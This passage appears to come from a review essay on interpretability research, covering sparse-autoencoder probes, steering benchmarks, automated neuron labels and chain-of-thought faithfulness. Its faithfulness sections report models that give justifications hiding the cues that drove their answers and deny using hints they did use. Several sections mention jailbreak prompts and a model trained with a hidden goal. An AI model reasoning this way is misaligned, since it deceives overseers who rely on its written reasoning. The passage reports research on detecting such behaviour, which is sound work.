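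With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers also limited training to as few as two examples and, separately, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAEs did not meaningfully improve results in either setting. When the researchers flipped up to half the training labels, they could no longer use validation data to choose fairly between probes, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

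Logistic regression also generalised better on average across eight datasets with altered test texts. One SAE direction detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5). On French translations its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The direction was therefore narrower than its label, "mentions of living rooms".

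The team then tried to explain Anthropic's positive result. Bricken and colleagues had recorded each direction's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, which lets a classifier use information from every token. They had built the baseline the same way, from the highest value of each raw number in the activations. This made a poor baseline because single numbers in an activation seldom mean anything by themselves.

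Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used each feature's highest activation across the whole prompt. When the researchers added a baseline probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had depended on the SAE probes reading the whole prompt while the baselines read only its end.

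This is strong evidence about classification with labelled data, but the team didn't claim that it applied to every use of SAEs. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had failed a test on the safety task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. In an earlier progress update, the team had named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

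They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary ones. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as its word count. The hardest test used different datasets, new jailbreaks and new innocent instructions.

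A plain linear probe scored 0.999 on this test. Probes restricted to one SAE direction couldn't fit even the training data well. With about 20 directions, they fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but they generalised clearly worse than the linear probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on some chat data closed only about half the gap.

A further experiment suggests that the SAEs had lost relevant information. The team trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of directions. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only 0.002 below probes trained on the original activations, but on the hardest test the gap was 0.048.

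The comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because the team had used SAEs to clean the data. One direction that responded to question marks separated the classes well, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. If they had missed this, the linear probe might have relied on the same accidental difference. They thought they could probably have found the problem in other ways.

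The team reduced its work on SAEs because of this experiment, parallel negative results and known faults in SAEs. Marks, the Anthropic researcher, objected to part of the reasoning in an exchange with Nanda. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not yield better classifiers. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs in particular. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap implied the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether their SAEs were at fault or whether "harmful intent" doesn't reduce to a few basic concepts. In either case, the linear probe is the better choice for detecting harmful prompts today.

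### Steering with AxBench

SAEs were also promoted as a way to steer models. In 2024, Anthropic researchers strengthened a direction related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to bring up the bridge in its answers. But they didn't compare this with simply asking the model to talk about the bridge. In January 2025, a Stanford-led team that included Geiger and Potts published this kind of comparison in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It covered 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B.

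The concepts came from existing labels for SAE directions. For each one, a language model wrote 72 training texts that expressed the concept, and the team added 72 that didn't. The simplest supervised method, difference in means, averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

*w* = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

A researcher detects the concept by measuring how far a new activation points along *w*, and steers the model by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations as it generates text. SAE steering works the same way, but with a direction from the SAE's dictionary.

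A language model graded each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer graded 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any criterion makes the score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

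| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, direction chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, direction chosen with training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that more than 80% of the SAE-steered answers failed completely on at least one criterion. Difference in means did better but also failed on most answers. The linear probe, also a simple method, was excellent at detection but worse than SAEs at steering. The two attribution methods in the detection test, gradient times input and integrated gradients, scored 0.246 and 0.426, both worse than guessing.

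Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic labels had hurt the SAEs' performance. Their detection results support this, since using the training texts to choose the direction raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, about as good as counting words. The same change didn't improve steering, so a direction that responds to a concept may be unable to make the model write about it.

### Choosing better directions

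In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) started from the difference between what activates a direction and what the direction does. One direction in an early layer of Gemma 2 responded strongly to the word "primary". When they strengthened it, the model eventually wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A direction in a later layer, associated with "hair", scored zero on their measure of how well its associated words matched the words that activated it, but it made the model write a coherent passage about a girl's hair.

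To find directions of the second kind, Arad and colleagues first listed the 20 words that each direction favours when mapped onto the model's vocabulary. They then strengthened the direction while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the best-placed of those words:

output score = *P*(with the direction strengthened) − *P*(without)

where *P* is the word's probability × (1 − its rank ÷ vocabulary size). A high score means that the direction pushes the model towards the words it is supposed to promote. The check needs only one extra run of the model for each direction.

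They kept AxBench's concepts and grading but dropped directions with low output scores. The table shows the results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B, with a minimum output score of 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
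| SAE, rerun and filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered SAE scores are about three times the original ones, but filtering accounts for only part of the gain. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain had already appeared in the rerun without filtering. To explain the rerun's higher scores, Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the grading model is unstable. They didn't rerun the other methods, whose scores might also have changed.

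Filtering also changes what the comparison measures, because the SAE average covers only concepts whose directions passed, while the other averages cover all the concepts. The result is therefore good evidence that some SAE directions steer well and that a test that takes little compute can find them. It doesn't show whether the SAE has a usable direction for a particular concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels of SAE directions with users' topic tags. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A direction received a tag as its label if it was active often enough in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They dropped rare tags and directions with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches and steered with them. On several forums, the SAE directions came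 close to AxBench's LoRA score.

The better labels seem to have mattered more than the output score, since removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each direction. They presented this as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues say they also chose it separately for each concept. The new study did use 20 instructions instead of 10, and it set a direction's strength to a fixed value, whereas AxBench added to the activation.

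Their comparison with LoRA has the same weakness as the earlier one, because it compares the best-matched SAE directions with a score for a different list of concepts. Prompting also improved on the new labels and again scored highest. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting is a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. They still call steering controlled damage and see more use for it in research, where it can confirm what a direction does.

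Researchers are still working on how to choose SAE directions for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the directions that correlate best with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering. It adds related directions that point the same way as a supervised probe. Selected SAE directions can now compete with some supervised methods, but prompting remains the best way to make a model write about a given topic. Methods for improving SAEs also increasingly use labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

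### When there are no labels

A linear probe or a difference in means needs examples of the concept, so it is the wrong baseline for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to find it. Some teams had SAEs, and one of those won, with its member in New York finishing before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.

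Methods used for discovery also need baselines, but of a different kind. Marks later reported that searching the model's training data by meaning had also worked well in this game. He took this mainly as a sign that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than he had thought, because other methods make training data easier to understand than researchers had realised. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for faults in their datasets, an SAE direction that responded to punctuation led them to notice that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop and human ones with a space. They could also have found this by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and seeing where it responded most strongly.

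The SAE retained some advantage on another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. A single SAE direction and logistic regression both exposed bad labels, but the SAE direction agreed with the vote on the disputed sentences considerably more often than logistic regression did.

Marks saw another use for SAEs, between discovery and classification. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. If nobody has data that separate gender from profession, a person can read the labels of the SAE directions and switch off those about gender. Marks and colleagues did this in 2024. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, and Marks agreed that this was a reason to be less confident that the method would succeed on harder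 cases. He still thought that few other methods could attempt the problem without the missing data. Another participant doubted that the problem would often arise, because developers could put the same effort into collecting the data.

One of Nanda's colleagues compared SAEs with clustering algorithms, which researchers can use to look for patterns without assuming that these are the model's true concepts. On that view, SAEs should be compared with other ways of generating hypotheses, including ones that need no access to the model's internals and no compute-intensive training beforehand. So far, the evidence that SAEs outperform these methods comes from a few cases.

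### What the SAE researchers relearned

Work in mechanistic interpretability has adopted the control task and credited its source. Barez and colleagues explain selectivity in their survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety and attribute it to Hewitt and Liang. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control task to probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on the activation's position in the reasoning, so the paper gives all activations at the same position the same random label and measures how well a probe learns those labels.

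At least one team, Kantamneni's, relearned the broader habit of looking for a strong baseline. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "personally learned the importance of strong baselines". They had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried harder to find a good alternative. Their paper doesn't cite Hewitt and Liang. The safety community had also overlooked a warning from within. In the discussion with Marks, a former MATS participant recalled finding in 2023 that differences in means worked well for both classification and steering. The result appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and the participant thought it deserved more attention.

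People close to the safety community ran several of the decisive comparisons. Kantamneni and Engels did their study within MATS, with Nanda as the main senior researcher, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind ran the test on harmful prompts. He has since called himself a convert to probes, a technique he notes is much older than mechanistic interpretability. AxBench came mainly from Stanford's NLP researchers, who had less need to relearn the value of simple baselines. But it also had support from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and Nanda advised on choosing SAE directions.

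The best-known defence of SAEs came from the NLP side. Belinkov, who had complained in 2023 that safety researchers overlooked better baselines, was one of its three authors. BlackboxNLP cites the paper in its 2026 Reproducibility Challenge as an example of how more careful methods can show that a tool is useful after earlier negative results.

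## Explanations in words, from neuron labels to written reasoning

Attribution scores, SAE directions and patching maps are numbers that somebody has to interpret, and language models increasingly write the interpretations. One model labels another model's neuron, or a model writes out the reasoning behind its own answer. These explanations are easy to read but may be wrong about what the network computes. NLP researchers had warned about this when they distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and by 2020 they were also testing whether explanations taught people anything about a model.

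### Predicting a model from its explanations

In these tests, a person reads explanations of a model's outputs and then predicts the model's outputs for other inputs. Researchers call a model simulatable to the extent that people can do this. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods with 32 trained undergraduates. One model classified film reviews and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and guessed its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and guessed again. In a second version of the test, they saw one input with its output and explanation, and predicted the output for an edited copy of that input.

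Participants never had to predict the model's output on examples they had seen explained, because some explanations state the predicted probability. The test inputs were split equally between the model's correct answers and its mistakes, so participants could not do well just by solving the task themselves.

Few of the explanations helped. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, and a method that compares each input with a typical example raised it by almost 10 points on the edited inputs. On film reviews, no method changed accuracy by more than 4 points, which was well within the margin of error, though the study was too small to rule out modest benefits. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them with the edited inputs, so ratings are a poor substitute for testing.

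Explanations written as sentences raise a further problem, because they often contain the answer. "The reviewer praises the film, so the review is positive" lets anyone predict the output "positive" without learning how the model works. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. Using a language model as the reader, they estimated that even human-written explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They didn't treat leakage as a fault in itself, but corrected for it:

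gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

adjusted score = ½ × (average gain when the explanation leaks + average gain when it doesn't)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The plain average gain is 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5.

Both problems came back when larger language models replaced human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) again used test cases where the model being explained was wrong half the time, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 with only the task description and class names, so they must have matched at least 40% of the explained model's mistakes without seeing any explanation. Explanations then added little to their scores. Earlier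 researchers had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this kind of guessing. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only revealed which name each label stood for, and it beat every real explanation method.

### One neuron with three meanings

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of coats, pockets or briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets could easily have written a confident label that failed on the other two.

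To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether each group came from the top of a ranking or was drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 |

The patterns were real, but random directions produced them as often as neurons did. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together and each dataset in its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other, even if the direction has no general meaning. They advised researchers to test every label on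 several datasets.

This warning came from Google researchers who cited the circuits work. One of them, Martin Wattenberg, co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition. The warning also reached at least one mechanistic team. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, supervised by Nanda, cited the BERT paper in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) and used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for a problem with patching.

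### Labels written by GPT-4

In May 2023, OpenAI automated the labelling. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and to check the labels:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 uses the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a passage.
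3. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the label's score.

This is a simulation test in which the reader predicts a neuron's activation instead of the model's output. Testing a hypothesis by using it to predict data is an obvious idea, so the similarity does not show that OpenAI took it from NLP.

In its announcement of the same name, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI knew of the labels' main weaknesses when it published. It acknowledged that they describe a correlation and could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, which is close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues had found, and that they don't cover what a neuron does to the rest of the network. According to the full paper's credits, the team had also run experiments that scored labels by ablation, and one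 member had noticed that explanations were too broad.

Four months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), a BlackboxNLP paper by a Stanford-led team that included Potts, measured how serious those weaknesses were. The team tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. When a phrase fitted the label, the neuron was active 64% of the time. Of the phrases that activated the neuron, only half fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and also for a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

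Huang and colleagues explain how such a label can still get a high score. OpenAI's score used ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label's predictions are wrong, but the error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance is

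1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The label would therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues avoided this by writing test sentences for each phrase the label covers, including phrases that are rare in ordinary text.

They also tested whether the neurons played the role their labels described. If some neurons represent years, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into the model as it reads "The year after 2023 is" should change its answer to 2001. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how well GPT-4's labels matched it and swapped the values of the highest-ranked ones. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Swapping neurons whose activity followed the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the layers contained the information, but the labels were poor at identifying which neurons held it.

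Some labels were also too vague to test strictly. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. Huang and colleagues suspected that a programming language would suit such explanations better than English.

They cited neither the BERT paper nor the simulatability studies, although several of them came from NLP. They did thank two of the OpenAI authors for discussing the tests with them, and this contact with the other community helped the paper more than the older NLP literature did.

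Researchers still routinely used language models to write labels after they moved from neurons to SAE directions, and the same problems persisted. Heap and colleagues used a related procedure when they obtained high scores on random transformers, and the "living room" direction that missed the French phrase is an example of the BERT illusion across languages. With newer tools, such as the activation oracles in BlackboxNLP's Reproducibility Challenge, researchers skip the label and train a model to answer questions about activations directly.

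### How "faithfulness" entered safety research

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out intermediate steps first. This text is called a chain of thought, and safety researchers hope to monitor it for signs of dangerous plans. That only works if the text has some relationship to how the model reaches its answer. Interest in this relationship predates large language models. Hase and Potts (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues trained models to explain their answers in sentences in 2018. A year later, they showed that an inconsequential change to the prompt could make a model contradict its own explanation.

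In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention. They gave models prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by making "(A)" correct in every worked example. The models often chose the favoured answer and justified it with reasoning that never mentioned the pattern. The paper's title called these justifications "unfaithful explanations".

Two months later, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) quoted Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness on its second page. All but one of its 30 authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers altered a 175-billion-parameter model's written reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and checked whether its answers changed.

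| Change to the reasoning | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Whether the model had already settled on an answer | Reasoning changed over 60% of answers to algebra problems, but under 10% on three sets of science questions |
| Insert a mistake | The same | Almost the same ranking of tasks |
| Reword it | Whether the exact wording hides information | Accuracy stayed about the same |
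| Replace it with dots | Whether extra computation alone helps | No gain in accuracy |

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. They also raised the possibility that larger models may depend less on written steps because they can answer without them. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) challenges the measure on this ground.

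The definition clearly carried over. It is less clear that the tests did, because Lanham and colleagues cite neither ERASER nor the simulatability papers, even though cutting reasoning short resembles ERASER's deletion of words. They mostly cite ordinary machine-learning and NLP papers, along with a few LessWrong posts, including one Lanham wrote in 2022 on overseeing AI through its written reasoning. Individual researchers probably helped carry the vocabulary over. Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez co-wrote both Lanham's paper and Turpin's, and Bowman had earlier led the creation of a standard NLP dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

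### Tests of reasoning models

By 2025 developers were training "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought before answering. Researchers mostly test whether this reasoning is faithful with planted cues, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the cue changes the answer, the reasoning should mention it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models, even after accounting for false positives.

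Models still omit some cues, and how often they do so varies greatly with the model and the type of cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single rate can describe a model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models acknowledge cues more often in their reasoning than in the answers users see, so the measured rate also depends on where researchers look. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that deny seeing any hint while demonstrably using it.

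*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that every explanation leaves something out. For a monitor, though, what is left out matters more than how much. If a cue decided the answer, reasoning that omits it is useless for detecting the cue's influence, even if the rest is accurate.

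Planted cues are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead used pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether A is less than B and then whether B is greater than A. A model that argues for opposite answers to the two questions can't be applying the same reasoning to both.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests based on tricks and errors will detect less and less as models improve. They went back to simulatability, citing Hase and colleagues' work from 2020. In their test, a predictor model sees another model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, such as a diagnosis for a patient who differs only in age. It does this with and without the first model's explanation, and the score is

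normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 76%, they remove 6 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%. It is harmless here if an explanation leaks the original answer, because the predictor already has that answer in both conditions and must predict a different one.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own decision criteria that an outside observer lacks.

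Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. The stated principle was plausible, but it would have led any reader to predict that the model would choose to drive on again.

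Hase and Potts used simulatability to train models as well as to test them. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict the first one's answer to a changed question, and had the model rewrite reasoning that failed. For cues, this raised a combined measure of correct detections and correct rejections by about 35 points. On more general questions, accuracy rose by only 2 points, and the benefit did not extend to cues that argued against an answer. The model had mostly learned to report one kind of influence, which is useful for monitoring but much narrower than explaining its answers in general. Hase had also run the 2020 experiments, and Potts had worked on both causal abstraction and the neuron-label test, so they were applying their own earlier research to a safety problem.

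### What "faithful" means now

Researchers studying written reasoning adopted both the warning and its vocabulary, as Lanham's quotation and later citations show. Those studying neuron labels had to demonstrate the problem again, first for GPT-4's labels and then for SAE directions. They weren't relearning the lesson, because OpenAI itself stated the main limits of its labels. But researchers still didn't know how often the labels were wrong, and the scoring method made the errors hard to see.

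The word "faithful" has meanwhile acquired several working definitions.

| Work | When an explanation is faithful | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and Goldberg | It accurately reflects the reasoning behind the output | They proposed no test |
| Lanham and colleagues | The same | Change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
| Studies with planted cues | It mentions a cue that changed the answer | Count how often it does |
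| Mayne and colleagues | It helps an observer predict behaviour on related inputs | Compare predictions with and without it |
| *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) | The prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning | Compare the answer's dependence on prompt and reasoning, partly with gradients |

These tests can disagree about the same text. Suppose a model recognises a film review as positive as soon as it reads "incredible", then writes "The reviewer calls the film incredible, so the review is positive." Deleting that sentence doesn't change the model's answer, so the explanation fails Lanham's test. But the explanation is accurate, and it would help someone predict the model's answer if "horrible" replaced "incredible". Lanham and colleagues accepted that reasoning written after the decision could still be faithful.

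The drift is sometimes visible within one paper. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg did, then measures it with Mayne's normalised gain. But Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that a useful explanation need not be faithful. An explanation that improves predictions must contain some information about the model's behaviour, but can still describe a process the model never carried out.

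Lanham and colleagues said a key limitation of their work was that they had no independent way to find out how the model really reasons. Mechanistic methods might provide one, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuits to the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) set a strict standard for faithfulness, requiring that a model's activations encode a reasoning step and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. They distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is a monitor's ability to detect a particular behaviour from the text better than a simple baseline can.

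They first studied a model that looked for security flaws in code. Probes could predict from its activations which steps its reasoning contained, but classifiers given only the text did about as well, so the probes proved little. Removing one probe's direction gave better evidence, changing 15 of 59 verdicts against 5 to 11 for random directions, though the difference was only borderline significant. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct.

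In a second study, on factual questions with hints from an authority, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Seven kinds of internal analysis failed to find a compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful. A rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the monitor may not have needed the reasoning.

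## What the record says about research taste

We can only infer a researcher's taste from which problems they work on, which comparisons they skip, which results excite them and when they give up. Funding, computing power and the example of admired colleagues also influence these choices, so each one is only partial evidence of taste. The best-documented case is the mechanistic interpretability community's turn to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and its later retreat from them, because people on several sides wrote down their reasons, some of them before they knew the outcome.

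### Taste as mechanistic researchers describe it

Nanda's 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, distinguished the field by its culture, its research taste and the kinds of evidence its members cared about. They tended to study one model on one task in great detail, which he thought was less common in other research on model internals. He called the description fuzzy and admitted he was biased. He also linked to a review of the research on BERT, so readers who followed the link would have encountered the NLP literature.

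Nanda later tried to demystify taste in *My Research Process*, which defines it as the intuitions and judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, from choosing the problem to deciding whether to follow up an odd result. He thinks people mostly learn it, and compares the learner to a neural network with too little training data. A small experiment can give feedback within hours or days, but it may take months to learn whether the whole project was a good idea.

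Nanda's main remedy is mentors. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the learner should predict the answer, then work through any disagreement. This is faster than waiting for a project to fail, but it teaches the learner what the mentor thinks, and the mentor may be wrong. In a field with few experienced people, a mistaken enthusiasm could spread this way to many students before any of them sees evidence against it. Nanda also writes that people usually become confident well before their intuitions become reliable, and he advises them to write down predictions and check them later.

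Papers have a smaller role in his advice. Readers can learn from them by guessing the methods and results before looking, but publication bias distorts the sample and many papers are flawed. In 2025 he advised newcomers to spend at most a month on the essentials and then start small projects lasting one to five days. He also thinks taste from one field often transfers badly to another or brings unhelpful habits. He recommends neighbouring subjects such as linear algebra, machine-learning theory and software engineering. He doesn't list linguistics, though he doesn't present the list as complete.

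In their March 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend another part of this taste, which is to look before measuring. One of their examples is the discovery of cells, which Robert Hooke saw through a microscope without needing error bars. Doctors began counting white blood cells much later. Olah and Jermyn argue that a single number hides most of what is in rich data, and that researchers in a young field don't yet know which numbers to trust. They complain that some papers define a measure, claim that it tracks the property of interest and then compute it with great care. They admit to a similar mistake in their own work on training SAEs, where the statistics looked promising until someone inspected the directions.

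They look for a "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artefact of the method, rather than for statistical significance. They add that the pattern must not come from another source. Experiments with random weights had shown that some saliency maps look highly structured mainly because they copy the photograph. The condition is also hard to meet for SAE directions, since a random network can yield directions that respond neatly to a single word.

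### What NLP researchers rewarded

The research taste of the NLP explainability community is easiest to see in its institutions. Organisers of shared tasks, such as the BlackboxNLP competition on finding circuits, fix the data and the metric in advance, and anyone can enter. Reviewers for ACL conferences can ask for a missing baseline before a paper appears. From 2018 onwards, researchers also developed standard objections to a good probing score, such as that a probe can score well on a random encoder or learn arbitrary labels.

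NLP researchers took many of their questions from linguistics. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that early probing papers found local properties of the text in a network's lower layers. This matched the classical NLP pipeline, in which software labelled words before it analysed whole sentences. Experts have already labelled the answers to linguistic questions, so researchers can check what a probe returns. But a network may not use the categories that linguists find natural, and some probes recovered linguistic properties that were irrelevant to the model's task.

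Potts began in linguistics, which still works largely without benchmarks, and is therefore wary of Olah and Jermyn's argument. In 1995 Noam Chomsky presented his Minimalist Program as a research programme, not yet a theory. Thirty years later, linguists joke that it still isn't one. Potts worries that attention in such a field goes to groups that are already popular, because an unknown researcher with an unusual idea can't win it by doing well on a benchmark.

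Potts also acknowledges the opposite danger, that a benchmark can keep people refining old ideas, and would address it by making new benchmarks often. Potts, whose group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, thinks a company like Anthropic could afford a new version every week.

### The turn to sparse autoencoders

Potts is also sharply critical of the period from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, when, by Potts's account, people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing. Potts compares this to discussing carpentry with someone who turns out to mean only hammers. The decisive moment was Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. On 5 August 2024, Potts wrote on Twitter that the rapid convergence seemed premature, because SAEs had no record of empirical successes that would justify neglecting other options. Potts recalls that critical evaluations had little effect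 until influential people within the SAE movement became critical themselves, and that opinion then reversed abruptly.

Potts is a party to the dispute because he co-authored AxBench and helped develop distributed alignment search, a rival method. But Saphra and Wiegreffe support part of the account. In 2024 they observed that Anthropic's work often became the community's focus, and cited eleven works that followed its 2023 paper on SAEs. They also listed several circuits papers from 2024, so the convergence was never complete.

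SAE researchers had their reasons, and some had stated them in advance. The main one was superposition. In the 2022 guide, Nanda explained that if a network stores more features than it has dimensions, infinitely many combinations of features can produce the same activation. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (1, 1) could mean that the third feature is present or that the first two are:

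(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

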